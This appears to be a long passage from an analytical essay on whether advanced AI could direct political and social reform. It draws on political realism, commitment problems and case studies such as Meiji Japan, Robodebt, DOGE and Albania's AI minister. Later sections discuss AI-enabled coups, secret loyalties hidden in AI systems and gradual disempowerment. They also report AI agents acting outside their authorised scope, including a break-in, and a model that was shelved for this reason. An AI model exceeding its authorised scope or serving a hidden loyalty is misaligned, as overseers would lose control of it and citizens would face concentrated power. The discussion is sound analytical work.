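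Williams also believed that in the modern world only liberal states could meet the demand. Jubb (2022), in *Political Realism*, thinks this now looks wrong, because authoritarian governments such as China's often seem to meet their people's expectations. That appearance may be misleading, because people hide their opposition where criticism is dangerous.

The philosopher Raymond Geuss is a harsher kind of realist. In *Philosophy and Real Politics* (2008), he expanded Lenin's question "who whom?" to ask who does what to whom, and for whose benefit. He attacked "ethics-first" theories that work out what is right and only then turn to politics. In *Realism*, Jubb (2017) recounts that Geuss also accused Williams of paddling about in a puddle that Locke, Mill and Isaiah Berlin had left behind. Geuss doubted that the order liberal states provide deserved the respect Williams gave it.

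Geuss's question is a useful check on ambitious plans. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) want governments to stop pursuing economic growth, cap resource use, treat AI as a commons and favour tool-like systems over autonomous agents. If AI causes mass unemployment, they would add measures such as a wealth tax and a basic income. Under this plan, the owners of AI companies would lose control of their most valuable property, heavy industry would have to shrink or change, and rich households would pay any wealth tax. These groups can also afford the most lobbyists, and some of them would own the AI systems that the plan's supporters used to argue for it.

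*How to do realistic political theory (and why you might want to)* (Hall, 2015) includes a passage from Geuss on the optimistic assumptions that philosophers have tended to make. One is that gathering knowledge and using reason as vigorously as possible will be good for us, and many hopes for AI-assisted reform depend on it. Hall adds that nobody can usefully answer "what should we do?" by imagining an agent with the power to enact whatever we please. An optimist might reply that a superintelligence would be such an agent, but a realist would then ask whose orders it followed.

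Realists are wary of small, friendly examples. Jubb objects to the philosopher G. A. Cohen's argument for equality, which begins with a camping trip, because campers choose to go, share a goal and go home after a few days, whereas politics is coercive, is full of disagreement and shapes whole lives. The players who voted for a rule designed by an AI in Koster's half-hour sharing game were in a situation more like the camping trip than like politics.

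### The argument in four premises

These writers disagree about a good deal, but their objections to AI-directed reform fit together into one argument:

1. People will go on disagreeing about values, however well informed they are.
2. Rules distribute power, so a change of rules gives some people more of it and others less.
3. People who stand to lose power will resist, and they have that power when the reform begins.
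4. Consent has to come from the people concerned, and nobody can compute it on their behalf.

If all four are true, more intelligence can't turn reform into a technical problem whose solution everyone has to accept, so a director must still win people over or defeat them.

Advanced AI could partly weaken the realist claim that political disagreement is lasting. Many apparent conflicts of values are about facts, such as whether a new prison would reduce crime. Good evidence could settle some of these, but it wouldn't settle how much liberty a fall in crime is worth. AI may also give people new things to disagree about, such as whether a machine should be allowed to sentence criminals.

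The claim that rules distribute power is much harder to weaken. In a large reform, somebody has to run the new system and settle disputes about it, and if AI does that work, whoever can change its instructions has gained power. A clever designer can still find rules that leave nobody much worse off, and some rules, such as numbering a road Route 77, threaten hardly anyone.

Better forecasts could do the most to reduce resistance, because some of it comes from people who don't know they would gain. The economists Raquel Fernández and Dani Rodrik showed in 1991 how this can defeat a reform that would benefit a majority. Suppose that 49 of 100 voters know they would gain £5 each. Of the other 51, 11 would gain £5 and 40 would lose £2, but nobody knows which group they are in. Each of the 51 expects to lose about 50p, so the reform fails by 51 votes to 49, although 60 people would have gained.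 If an AI could tell each voter what to expect, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40.

Machiavelli's lukewarm friends would then have a definite benefit to defend. But predicting what will happen to one person is far harder than predicting an average, as the Fragile Families Challenge showed. The 40 losers would also learn from good forecasts exactly what they had to fear. And AI could reduce resistance in an uglier way, by helping a ruler defeat it or govern without needing anybody's cooperation.

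Greater intelligence does not weaken the premise about consent. A model might predict with near certainty that a woman would agree to sell her house, but the buyer still couldn't move in until she had agreed. The Habermas Machine predicts how people will rank statements, but those people still do the ranking themselves. Predicted consent is sometimes enough, as when surgeons operate on an unconscious patient who would surely have wanted it. They rely on it because they can't ask the patient, which is rarely true of a whole population. People can also consent by authorising an AI delegate to decide for them, but they must be able to withdraw that authorisation.

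### A promise that nobody can enforce

The sugar reform's gains exceed its losses by £100 million a year, so compensating the growers seems an easy way to overcome their resistance. If households paid them £60 million a year through taxes, the growers would end up £20 million a year better off than before the reform, and the households £80 million.

This reasoning comes from the economist Ronald Coase. According to the *Coase theorem*, people who can bargain without cost, and who have clear rights and enforceable contracts, will reach a deal that captures every possible joint gain, whoever starts with the rights. If politics worked the same way, powerful groups would sell their consent to any reform whose gains exceeded its costs, and societies would not keep wasteful rules for long.

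Daron Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) explains that such deals lack an enforcer. If a shop breaks a contract, the state will enforce a court's judgment against it, but no stronger body can make the state keep its own promises. The growers have influence today because they are rich and well organised. Once the ban ends, many of them will sell up and the group will lose influence, so a later government that wants £60 million for hospitals can stop paying them. Because the growers expect this, they block a reform that could have made everyone richer.

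Whether the growers should accept the bargain depends on how much they trust the payments to continue. Over ten years, they would lose £400 million and receive £600 million if every payment arrived. Suppose the first payment is certain, but each year after that there is a 90 per cent chance the payments continue, and once stopped they never resume. The growers can then expect about £391 million, slightly less than they would lose. If the yearly chance is 95 per cent, they can expect about £482 million and should accept. The households could raise their offer instead, but a bigger yearly payment gives a later government more reason to cancel it.

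A government that can borrow enough can avoid the problem by paying all the compensation in advance. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's yearly spending, to buy off the slave owners, who had the power to obstruct abolition. The people they had enslaved had the best claim to compensation but got nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners for several more years.

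An advance payment works less well when the loser is giving up power. A ruling family could accept a fortune in return for holding free elections, but it would be giving up control of the army and the courts that protect the fortune. Acemoglu and James Robinson applied this reasoning to nineteenth-century Russia and Austria, whose rulers, for fear of losing control, held back railways and factories that would have enriched their countries.

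Formal rules are another obstacle. A *veto player* is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change an existing rule. The political scientist George Tsebelis showed how veto players narrow the range of possible reforms. Suppose the country replaces its sugar ban with a 30 per cent tariff, and each veto player, comparing two rates, prefers the one closer to their favourite. The table adds the veto players one at a time.

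| Veto player | Favourite tariff | New rates it would accept | New rates that everyone so far would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 10% | below 30% | below 30% |
| Lower house | 20% | 10–30% | 10–30% |
| Upper house | 26% | 22–30% | 22–30% |
| Council of provinces | 35% | 30–40% | none |

Adding a veto player can shrink the range but never widen it. The council of provinces can keep the tariff at 30 per cent without a majority or a good argument. An AI could look for a package the council would accept, perhaps a 25 per cent tariff and a new irrigation scheme. But the government would build the scheme after the vote, so the council would again have to trust a promise.

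Veto players also make promises easier to trust. If the council of provinces must agree before anyone can repeal the growers' compensation, the payments are much more likely to continue. Everyone considering a deal knows that a director who governs alone can cancel the compensation as quickly as start the reform.

### Bargaining machines and automatic promises

Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argued in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that AI could make many more bargains possible. Each person would have an AI agent that knew what they wanted and negotiated for them at almost no cost. Suppose a nightclub would earn an extra £900 by staying open an hour later, and each of its thirty neighbours would put up with the noise for £20. If the club paid them £25 each, everybody would gain. Today, negotiating with thirty households would probably cost more than the deal is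 worth, but AI agents could settle it in seconds.

This reply is strong where the main obstacle is the expense and effort of bargaining. It would also help with the sugar ban, since an agent could keep track of a sum as small as its user's £14 and join ten million others to fight for it. That would reduce the imbalance Machiavelli described between a reform's fierce enemies and its lukewarm friends, although the growers would have agents too, perhaps better ones.

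But easier bargaining doesn't decide who has to pay whom. If the law lets the club open late, the neighbours have to pay it to be quiet, and they can't afford to. Politics determines the rights that people bring to the bargain. If every neighbour must sign, the last one could also hold out for £170 instead of £25 and still leave the club with a small profit. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies as well, because faster negotiation doesn't stop people from misstating what a deal is worth to them. Even if the agents handled all of this well, the club and its neighbours would rely on a court to enforce the deal, and a bargain with the state lacks that enforcement.

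Perhaps AI could enforce the payments. The government might give control of the sugar payments to an AI system that sends the growers their £60 million every year and ignores any minister who tells it to stop. If the system worked, it would close the gap that Acemoglu identified.

The arrangement then depends on who controls the enforcer. If the government can retrain the system or switch it off, the growers have only the government's promise. If nobody can, the growers are safe, but the country can't correct a mistake or redirect the money in a famine, and whoever wrote the system's instructions has bound later generations without their consent. People seeking power would also have a strong reason to capture an enforcer that could overrule the government. In 1947 Oakeshott mocked his own generation's search for "an innocuous power which may safely be made so great" that it could control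 all the others, and people who relied on this kind of AI enforcer would be hoping for the same thing.

Dividing control is more promising. The growers, the treasury and a court might each hold a key, and any two could change the payments together. This would be a small constitution with veto players, and its strength would depend on whether the court would side with the treasury under pressure. Countries have also used outside enforcers. Argentina issued bonds under New York law, and in 2016, after years of defeats in American courts, it paid creditors it had refused to pay for more than a decade. This worked because Argentina wanted to borrow abroad again, and a government that needs nothing from outsiders has less reason to obey them.

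AI can be useful by making promises more reliable, even if governments can still break them. In the sugar example, raising the yearly chance of payment from 90 to 95 per cent was enough to change the growers' answer. Automatic payments, public monitoring and quick detection of missed instalments could make that much difference in a country whose courts and voters already punish broken promises, but they would do little where nobody can punish the government.

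Another reply to the realists is that crises and founding moments do remake political orders. Machiavelli recognized that all his great founders had such an opportunity, and remarked that Theseus couldn't have shown his abilities if he hadn't found the Athenians dispersed. A lost war or a financial collapse can strip the old order's defenders of their money, weapons and reputation, leaving far fewer people able to resist. A director with a good AI could have detailed plans ready for such a moment.

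Crises are hard to rely on, though. Rivals can use the same opening, and forecasts of who will prevail are least reliable when the usual patterns have broken down. The democratic republic Germany founded after its defeat in 1918 lasted fourteen years, whereas the Federal Republic, founded after its defeat in 1945, still exists.

### Japan after 1868 and West Germany after 1945

In 1868 a group of samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, overthrew the shogun's government. They feared Western domination and wanted to make Japan rich and strong enough to escape the unequal treaties that Western powers had imposed. Over the next two decades they abolished more than 260 feudal domains, introduced conscription, compulsory schooling and a national land tax, and adopted a constitution. Foreigners in Japan lost their exemption from Japanese courts in 1899, and Japan regained full control of its tariffs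 in 1911. Judged by its leaders' own aims, this was one of the most successful redesigns of a society on record.

The reformers dealt with the losers in stages. In 1871 they took the feudal lords' domains but let them keep a tenth of the revenue, and the central government took over their debts. Samurai and their families, about one person in twenty, kept receiving the stipends their lords had paid. In 1873 the government began to build a conscript army, so it no longer depended on samurai to fight. Three years later it forced them to exchange their stipends for bonds that usually paid less, and inflation soon reduced the bonds' value. In 1877 the conscript army defeated a rebellion by samurai in the south-west, led by Saigō Takamori, who had helped to found the new government.

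This follows Acemoglu's problem almost step by step. The government kept paying the samurai while it needed them and cut their income after power had shifted. The redesign succeeded anyway, partly because the samurai could no longer stop it. But the 1889 constitution made the armed forces answerable to the emperor instead of the cabinet, and in the 1930s officers used this independence to pull Japan into war, a side effect of the redesign that few of its designers wanted.

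West Germany kept a similar promise for decades. Under a 1952 law, people whose property had survived the war owed half its 1948 value, and most of them could pay in instalments over nearly thirty years. The money went to those who had lost their homes and savings, including Germans whom other countries had expelled. In 1950 about one West German in six was an expellee. They had votes and, for a time, their own party, which joined the government in 1953. The instalments ran until 1979. Rapid economic growth made them easier to bear, so the expellees' votes don't fully explain why the promise was kept.

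These two cases show that a society can be deliberately redesigned, which most realists don't deny. Morgenthau thought a skilled statesman could achieve a good deal, and Williams was willing to explore more ambitious forms of democracy. They claim that reform is never neutral, but this risks saying too little, since anyone who looks hard enough can find somebody who lost by a change. A more useful version would make the testable prediction that governments break their promises more often to groups that have lost power than to groups that have kept it. Japan and West Germany fit this prediction, but historians would have to compare many more cases to establish it. An AI could have designed a fairer bond for the Japanese government in 1876, but the samurai would still have needed some way to make the government pay it.

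## Getting officials and citizens to carry out a change

A government that has won its vote or beaten its opponents still depends on other people to carry out the reform. Officials have to write the forms, inspect the buildings and pay the bills, and citizens have to follow the new rules. Few of these people can veto the law, and many support it, but they can still delay it, carry it out badly or ignore it. AI could make the government less dependent on them by doing their work or by watching whether they do it.

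### Seventy agreements in Oakland

In 1966 the Economic Development Administration, an American federal agency, promised about $23 million to create some 3,000 jobs in Oakland, California. *Public Policy Implementation Modeling* describes the aim as reducing persistent unemployment among minorities. The agency would pay for an aircraft hangar, a marine terminal and other public works, and the employers who used them would hire people who had long been out of work. Nearly everyone involved approved of the plan. Three years later, the agency had spent only a small part of the money, and the programme had created very few jobs.

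According to *The EDA in Oakland*, Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1984, first published in 1973) traced the trouble in Oakland to "the complexity of joint action". The study found no powerful opponent to blame. Instead, many organisations had to agree, each had its own priorities, and an agreement could break down after they had reached it. The Navy, for example, objected to the marine terminal because of flights from its nearby air station.

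Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 separate agreements that the programme needed. If the agreements are independent, the chance of securing all of them is the product of their individual chances, as with the nine steps of a reform. The table compares this programme with one that needs ten agreements.

| Chance of each agreement | All 70 succeed | All 10 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 90% |
| 95% | 3% | 60% |
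| 90% | 0.06% | 35% |

AI could plausibly reduce the number of agreements a change needs. If one system checked a building plan against the safety, environmental and spending rules in an afternoon, a single office might give the approvals that now take seven offices. If each agreement has a 95 per cent chance of being reached, cutting the number from 70 to ten raises the chance of success from 3 per cent to 60 per cent. Keeping all 70 and raising the chance of each to 99 per cent would increase the chance of success to only 49 per cent.

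The political scientist Elinor Bowen objected in 1982 that a refusal is rarely final. If officials can ask a second time with the same 95 per cent chance, each agreement becomes 99.75 per cent likely, and all 70 succeed 84 per cent of the time. The agreements aren't independent either. An official can bundle several approvals into one request, drop the part of a policy that causes trouble, or begin with supporters whose agreement persuades others. If the first 10 agreements are each 95 per cent likely, and winning them makes each of the other 60 99.9 per cent likely, the programme succeeds 56 per cent of the time.

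*Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) went further and found no empirical basis for the probabilities. The table therefore can't show how likely a real programme is to succeed. It is more useful as a warning that a plan can fail even though each person involved would probably agree to it.

Asking again also takes time. If a programme needs 70 agreements and each has a 95 per cent chance of being given, it can expect three or four refusals. If these come one after another and each takes six months to resolve, the delay is nearly two years. AI could draft a better offer overnight, but the other side would still have to consider it. Where AI makes an approval unnecessary, whoever holds it still has to give it up. The Navy wanted a say over the terminal because it had aircraft to protect, so it would have had little reason to leave the decision to another agency's software.

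### Doing without people

A director could instead try to do without other people's cooperation. Until now, even violent rulers have needed a lot of it. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz took Berlin with several thousand troops, and Germany's elected government fled. But Kapp gave up within five days, after senior civil servants refused to carry out his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut down the trains and power supply.

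Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove a ruler's need for people's cooperation. Soldiers, civil servants and workers can refuse a ruler today because the ruler has nobody else to do their jobs. If AI could do those jobs, a head of state could replace them with systems loyal to one person, which Davidson and colleagues call singular loyalty. They also warn that someone who builds the systems could give them a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, and that a small group could keep the most powerful AI for itself and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computers. They think an AI-enabled coup could happen even in an established democracy.

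Replacing people with copies of one AI can also make it more likely that everyone obeys an order. Suppose an unlawful order needs the obedience of 20 commanders, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is only 12 per cent. Twenty copies of the same AI would usually all make the same choice, so the chance that all obey would be close to 90 per cent. Real commanders are less independent than this because each watches what the others do, which can help a mutiny spread or prevent one. A lawful reformer would benefit in the same way, since copies of one AI could give most of Oakland's 70 approvals together.

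*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower version of the problem, in which nobody has to seize power. The paper argues that governments look after citizens partly because they need citizens' taxes, labour and military service. If AI provides most of a government's income and does most of the work, that reason weakens, even if elections continue. Each step may look sensible to the people who take it. A finance ministry that automates its tax office saves money, and a company that doesn't automate may lose customers to one that does.

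Kulveit and colleagues compare a future in which governments don't need their citizens' labour to states that live off oil, many of which neglect their people. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, so the need for labour can't be the only thing that makes a government answer to its citizens. Their argument also poses a problem for anyone who hopes to direct the change. Even if citizens lose influence, it gives no reason to expect that any particular ruler will gain it, because competition between companies and states would determine much of what happens.

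### How fast organisations could change over

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a much slower transition. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that however quickly AI's capabilities improve, organisations can put them to use only as fast as people can reorganise their work. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as they often are in the work of armies, courts and welfare offices.

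A slow transition would make a coup harder, because officials who see their replacements arriving would have time to object while the ruler still needs them. Voters, courts and rival politicians would also have years to notice that only one person controlled the new systems.

The comparison is weaker in two respects. First, advanced AI could rewrite a ministry's software, translate its old records and train the remaining staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory it was installed in. Second, most of the caution that Narayanan and Kapoor describe comes from organisations that suffer the consequences of their own mistakes. A hospital that installs a bad diagnostic system may face lawsuits, but a ruler who wants a loyal police force may accept errors that no hospital would. Such a ruler would not have to automate the whole economy first. Kapp already had the troops but lacked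 a few thousand clerks, bankers and railway workers.

### Surveillance as enforcement

AI can also enforce rules on people a director still needs. If speeding saves a driver time worth £2 and the fine is £100, the fine deters the driver only if the chance of being caught is above 2 per cent. Police officers with radar guns may not catch that share of speeders on a quiet road, but cameras that read every number plate would catch nearly everyone, so even a £3 fine would be enough. Cheap detection lets a government enforce rules that were previously too expensive to police.

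The best evidence on political control comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Martin Beraja, David Yang and colleagues (2023) found that local police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area. They combined nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020.

Police buy facial recognition where they expect unrest, so comparing cities could not show whether the technology reduced it. Beraja and colleagues instead used the weather, which affects whether people protest but not what the police bought earlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good weather raises the number of incidents from 10 to 14 in cities with little facial recognition, but only from 10 to 12 in cities with a lot. The difference of two is an estimate of how many incidents the technology prevented. Beraja and colleagues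 did find that good weather increased unrest less in cities with more facial recognition.

The design deals with the most obvious objection, but others remain. Cities that bought facial recognition may have strengthened their police in other ways at the same time. The database also depends on journalists, so if surveillance frightened witnesses into silence, unrest would appear to fall by more than it had. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against the government's Covid restrictions despite years of investment in cameras. The police later traced some of the protesters, but the government abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks of the protests.

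Keeping people off the streets is also much easier than getting them to do a job well. Two trials in the Indian state of Rajasthan, both involving the charity Seva Mandir, tested whether machines could at least get people to come to work. In the first, Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan gave teachers in the charity's schools cameras with tamper-proof date stamps. A pupil photographed the teacher at the start and end of each day, and the charity based teachers' pay on how many days they worked. Teachers were absent 21 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent in similar schools without cameras, and pupils' test scores rose.

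*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (2008), by Duflo, Abhijit Banerjee and Rachel Glennerster, describes the other trial. Government nurses recorded their attendance on time-stamping machines, and the state health service was supposed to cut the pay of those who stayed away. Attendance improved at first, but then local health officials excused more and more absences, and 18 months after the scheme began, it had no effect. The machines still recorded who was at work, but the nurses' superiors no longer wanted to punish anyone.

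AI could have detected the rise in excuses within weeks, reported it to the state capital, and deducted the pay without asking the local officials. The nurses and local officials would then have appealed to whoever could change the system's settings. Even if the deductions had continued, they would have given nurses a reason to show up, but not to care for patients. Workers who resent a rule can often bring an office almost to a halt by doing only what the rule requires.

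### Robodebt

Governments have already tried to use automation to reduce their dependence on officials, though with tools much weaker than advanced AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, was meant to find people who had been overpaid welfare. Computers spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported at the time.

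A woman might earn A$26,000 in six months of work, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other six. Robodebt would average her income to A$1,000 a fortnight for the whole year, including the 13 fortnights in which she had truthfully reported no income. She would then have to find old payslips to prove that she owed no money. The automated system sent out about 20,000 letters a week, which was about as many income mismatches as staff had previously looked into in a year.

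The scheme unlawfully raised about US$1.2 billion from 433,000 people, according to the minister quoted in TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients*. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called it a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* reports. The government had expected the scheme to save billions, but the commission put its net cost at about A$565 million.

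The government already knew that incomes vary over a year, so a more capable system would not have added that knowledge, though it could have collected the payslips itself. Lawyers in the social services department had warned before the scheme began that averaging incomes in this way had no basis in the law. Ministers and senior officials went ahead because they wanted the savings. Automation made this easier because it removed the staff who would have seen, case by case, that the debts were wrong.

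The repayments and the search for those responsible have taken longer than the scheme did. The government settled a class action in 2020 and in September 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate six officials whom the royal commission had referred to it, but later reopened the matter and heard 39 witnesses in private. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises the decision to hold the hearings in private. The commission found that two of the six had acted corruptly, and no prosecution followed, according to *Australia’s anti-corruption commissions have gone too far*, a critical opinion article in Online Opinion.

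### The Department of Government Efficiency

The US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Donald Trump created in January 2025, began by removing officials. Elon Musk, who led it in practice for its first months, had spoken of cutting federal spending by as much as $2 trillion. The federal civilian workforce shrank by about a tenth that year, but spending rose by about 4 per cent in the 2025 financial year because most of the budget goes on pensions, health care, defence and interest, which DOGE could not cut on its own. By October 2025, DOGE claimed to have saved about $214 billion, but its records were unreliable and had once listed an $8 million contract as $8 billion.

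DOGE also used AI to choose what to cut. In June 2025 the investigative news organisation ProPublica described a tool that a DOGE engineer had written for the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans. The tool used a language model to judge whether the department could do without each contract, but gave the model only the first few pages. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts and valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Models of late 2026 would make far fewer such mistakes if they read the whole contract. But deciding which services a hospital can do without would still require knowledge of that hospital that its staff have and contracts rarely contain.

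In November 2025 Scott Kupor, the government's head of personnel, told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a centralised body. The order that set up its temporary organisation had scheduled it to end on 4 July 2026. DOGE's record is good evidence that a determined government can remove officials quickly, but much weaker evidence about what AI could do in their place, because DOGE cut most of the jobs without introducing AI systems to do the work. In February 2025 the government dismissed staff at the agency that maintains its nuclear warheads, and within days it was trying to rehire most of them.

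### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible", according to DW. Opposition members banged on their desks until the speaker cut the session short after 25 minutes, but the government's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament (Fortune, 2025).

Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services, and the available figures still cover only that work. 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* describes a video message in which the government says the system has handled more than three million interactions and helped issue over 160,000 documents. Such help can make a reform more likely to succeed, since some people break rules only because they can't work out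 which form to fill in. The figures don't measure whether tenders have become more honest.

The German Council on Foreign Relations judged in December 2025 that Diella, Albania's AI minister, had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, according to Charter97 (2026). That is hard to reconcile with IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which reports that in August 2026 the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. The Media and Information Agency's undated statement *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* gives autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement.

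In November 2026 Rama presented a new centralised purchasing system in which AI will assess risks, prepare documents and keep a virtual file on each business (Albeu, *Rama on the new procurement model*). On 17 November he also announced a second AI system, Gjoni (Kokonozi, 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). Rama now says that anyone with doubts will be able to check the process by hand (Albeu, *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*). This promise is more modest than the one he made in 2025, and probably better, because a losing bidder who can inspect every page has less need to trust the software.

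Albania's Constitutional Court has rejected a request by 39 members of parliament to strike down the presidential decrees behind Diella's appointment, with two judges dissenting. The court held that Diella is a tool for processing data in public procurement and not a minister in the legal sense, because a program has no legal capacity of its own (*Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale*, 2026). The people who run it therefore remain responsible for what it does.

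The National Agency for the Information Society, which built and oversees Diella, is at the centre of a corruption investigation, according to IntelliNews. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group, and more than €40 million in property and cash is subject to seizure. As of August 2026, prosecutors had not indicted any of these officials, and Diella's development was not among the allegedly rigged tenders. But even an AI that judged bids perfectly on the information it received could favour the wrong company if an official altered the criteria or the file.

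### Whether the director controls the AI

A director who relies on AI in place of officials also needs the AI to do what it is told. Developers could not guarantee this in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which their agents had acted outside their authorised scope, including the break-in at Hugging Face. In September 2026, the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* cited a report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in those tests. A ministry that bought such a system would know less about it than OpenAI, which built the model and could test it as it liked.

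Later systems may be far more reliable, but a government would also use them on a very large scale. If a welfare ministry's AI took a million actions a day and 99.999 per cent of them stayed within its instructions, ten a day would not. Auditors could deal with ten scattered mistakes, but they would have more trouble if the failures all came in the same unusual situation, such as a bank run or a disputed election. Every copy of the system might then go wrong at once, whereas a bad official in one district usually doesn't stop officials in other districts from doing their jobs.

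Other people might control the AI without the director knowing. The company that trained it could have given it a secret loyalty, as Davidson and colleagues fear, or a foreign intelligence service could have stolen the passwords. A system that obeys one person without question makes this worse, because anybody who can impersonate that person can take over everything the system runs. Bankers refused to pay Kapp because he lacked the proper authority, and a well-designed system would also check whether the person giving an order has the authority to give it.

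Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to build AI that refuses to help with coups, audit it for hidden loyalties, and give several parties access to the most capable systems. These safeguards would restore part of the protection that officials provide today by disobeying. A lawful reformer should be able to accept them, although an AI that mistook a lawful order for an illegal one might refuse it in every office in the country at once. A director who wants to escape other people's vetoes has reason to remove the safeguards, even though they also protect against theft and error.

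Keeping people trained to take over the work would limit the damage if an AI system failed. They would need regular practice, because a tax inspector who has approved an AI's decisions for ten years may no longer be able to assess a company alone. They would also need the authority to switch the system off, which they could use to stop a reform they opposed.

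## Changing social norms

Norms are harder to direct than laws because they rest on what people expect of one another, and a reformer has to change those expectations in many people at about the same time. Changing their private opinions may not be enough. In 1968 most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. A white family that had come to dislike segregation but thought its neighbours still wanted it had reason to keep quiet, and its silence helped mislead the neighbours. Behaviour can also change without a change in private opinions, if people learn that others already agree with them.

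### One person in a hundred

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) uses a simple model to show that a group's behavior can depend on a single person. The model applies to choices between two actions, such as whether to join a strike or whether to walk out of a boring lecture, where the appeal of each action depends on how many others choose it. A person's *threshold* is the number of others who must act before that person will.

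In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, and those two are enough for the person with threshold 2. Eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, nobody joins the first rioter and the riot ends there, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

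More generally, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r of the crowd is acting now, the share acting at the next step is F(r), and the process stops when F(r) = r. The spread of thresholds therefore matters as well as the average. Granovetter modeled a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people rioted when the standard deviation was just below 12.2, and nearly everybody did when it was just above.

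Even someone who knew every resident's threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in, would struggle to produce change reliably. Suppose a city's thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99, and each crowd is a random sample of 100 residents. Granovetter calculated that about half of such crowds would produce one rioter or none. In the same model, all 100 people join in fewer than 3 per cent of crowds. Recruiting activists who will act whatever others do helps, but it takes a lot of them. With ten activists in the crowd, everybody joins about 27 per cent of the time, and with 30, about 62 per cent.

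Friendships complicate the forecast further. Suppose a man will join a riot once half the crowd has, and 48 of 100 people have joined so far. If he gives friends twice the weight of strangers, and 15 of his 20 friends in the crowd have joined, he counts 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins too. When one of Granovetter's co-workers added friendships to the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result under most settings was one rioter instead of 100.

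Many norms are less finely balanced than this, and a change with plenty of willing early movers can still succeed without a few of them. But a director can't tell from the average opinion in a survey which kind of norm they are dealing with. An AI would need to know who watches whom and the thresholds of particular people, especially those who might move early.

### Why revolutions surprise everyone

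People may also hide the opinions that a forecaster needs to know. The economist Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, called this *preference falsification*. People who come to dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. Since everyone sees only the opinions others choose to show, the government looks secure even to its opponents. A minor event that slightly increases visible opposition can then bring the government down. In the square with one rioter, a rumour that lowered one person's threshold from 2 to 1 would lead everybody to riot.

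In Leipzig, East Germany, about 70,000 people marched against the government on 9 October 1989, and about 300,000 marched three weeks later. Even revolutionaries can fail to foresee such a change. Kuran recalled in an interview with the online magazine Persuasion that Lenin told an audience he would never see the great revolution, a few weeks before the Russian revolution of February 1917.

Kuran seems too optimistic in saying in the interview that people would have no trouble foreseeing these events if everyone's preferences were "written on their foreheads". The two crowds in Granovetter's square had almost identical preferences, so a forecaster who measured them with a tiny error could still have predicted the wrong result. An AI that learned from history books would also be relying on accounts that make revolutions seem more predictable than they were. Kuran argued that a revolution looks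 inevitable afterwards because it exposes conflicts that people had hidden.

### Correcting mistaken beliefs

If people follow a norm only because they misjudge what others think, telling them the truth may change what they do. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) tested this in Saudi Arabia, where fewer than 15 per cent of women had jobs in 2017 and husbands usually had the final say. The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of 30 from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. But about three-quarters underestimated how many others in their group had agreed, when paid for accurate guesses.

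The researchers then told a random half of the men the true number. Every man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Among the men told the number, 32 per cent chose the app, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Men who had underestimated the support accounted for the increase. Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the others. Six per cent said their wives had had an interview, compared with 1 per cent. Slightly more of the informed men's wives had jobs, but the sample was too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

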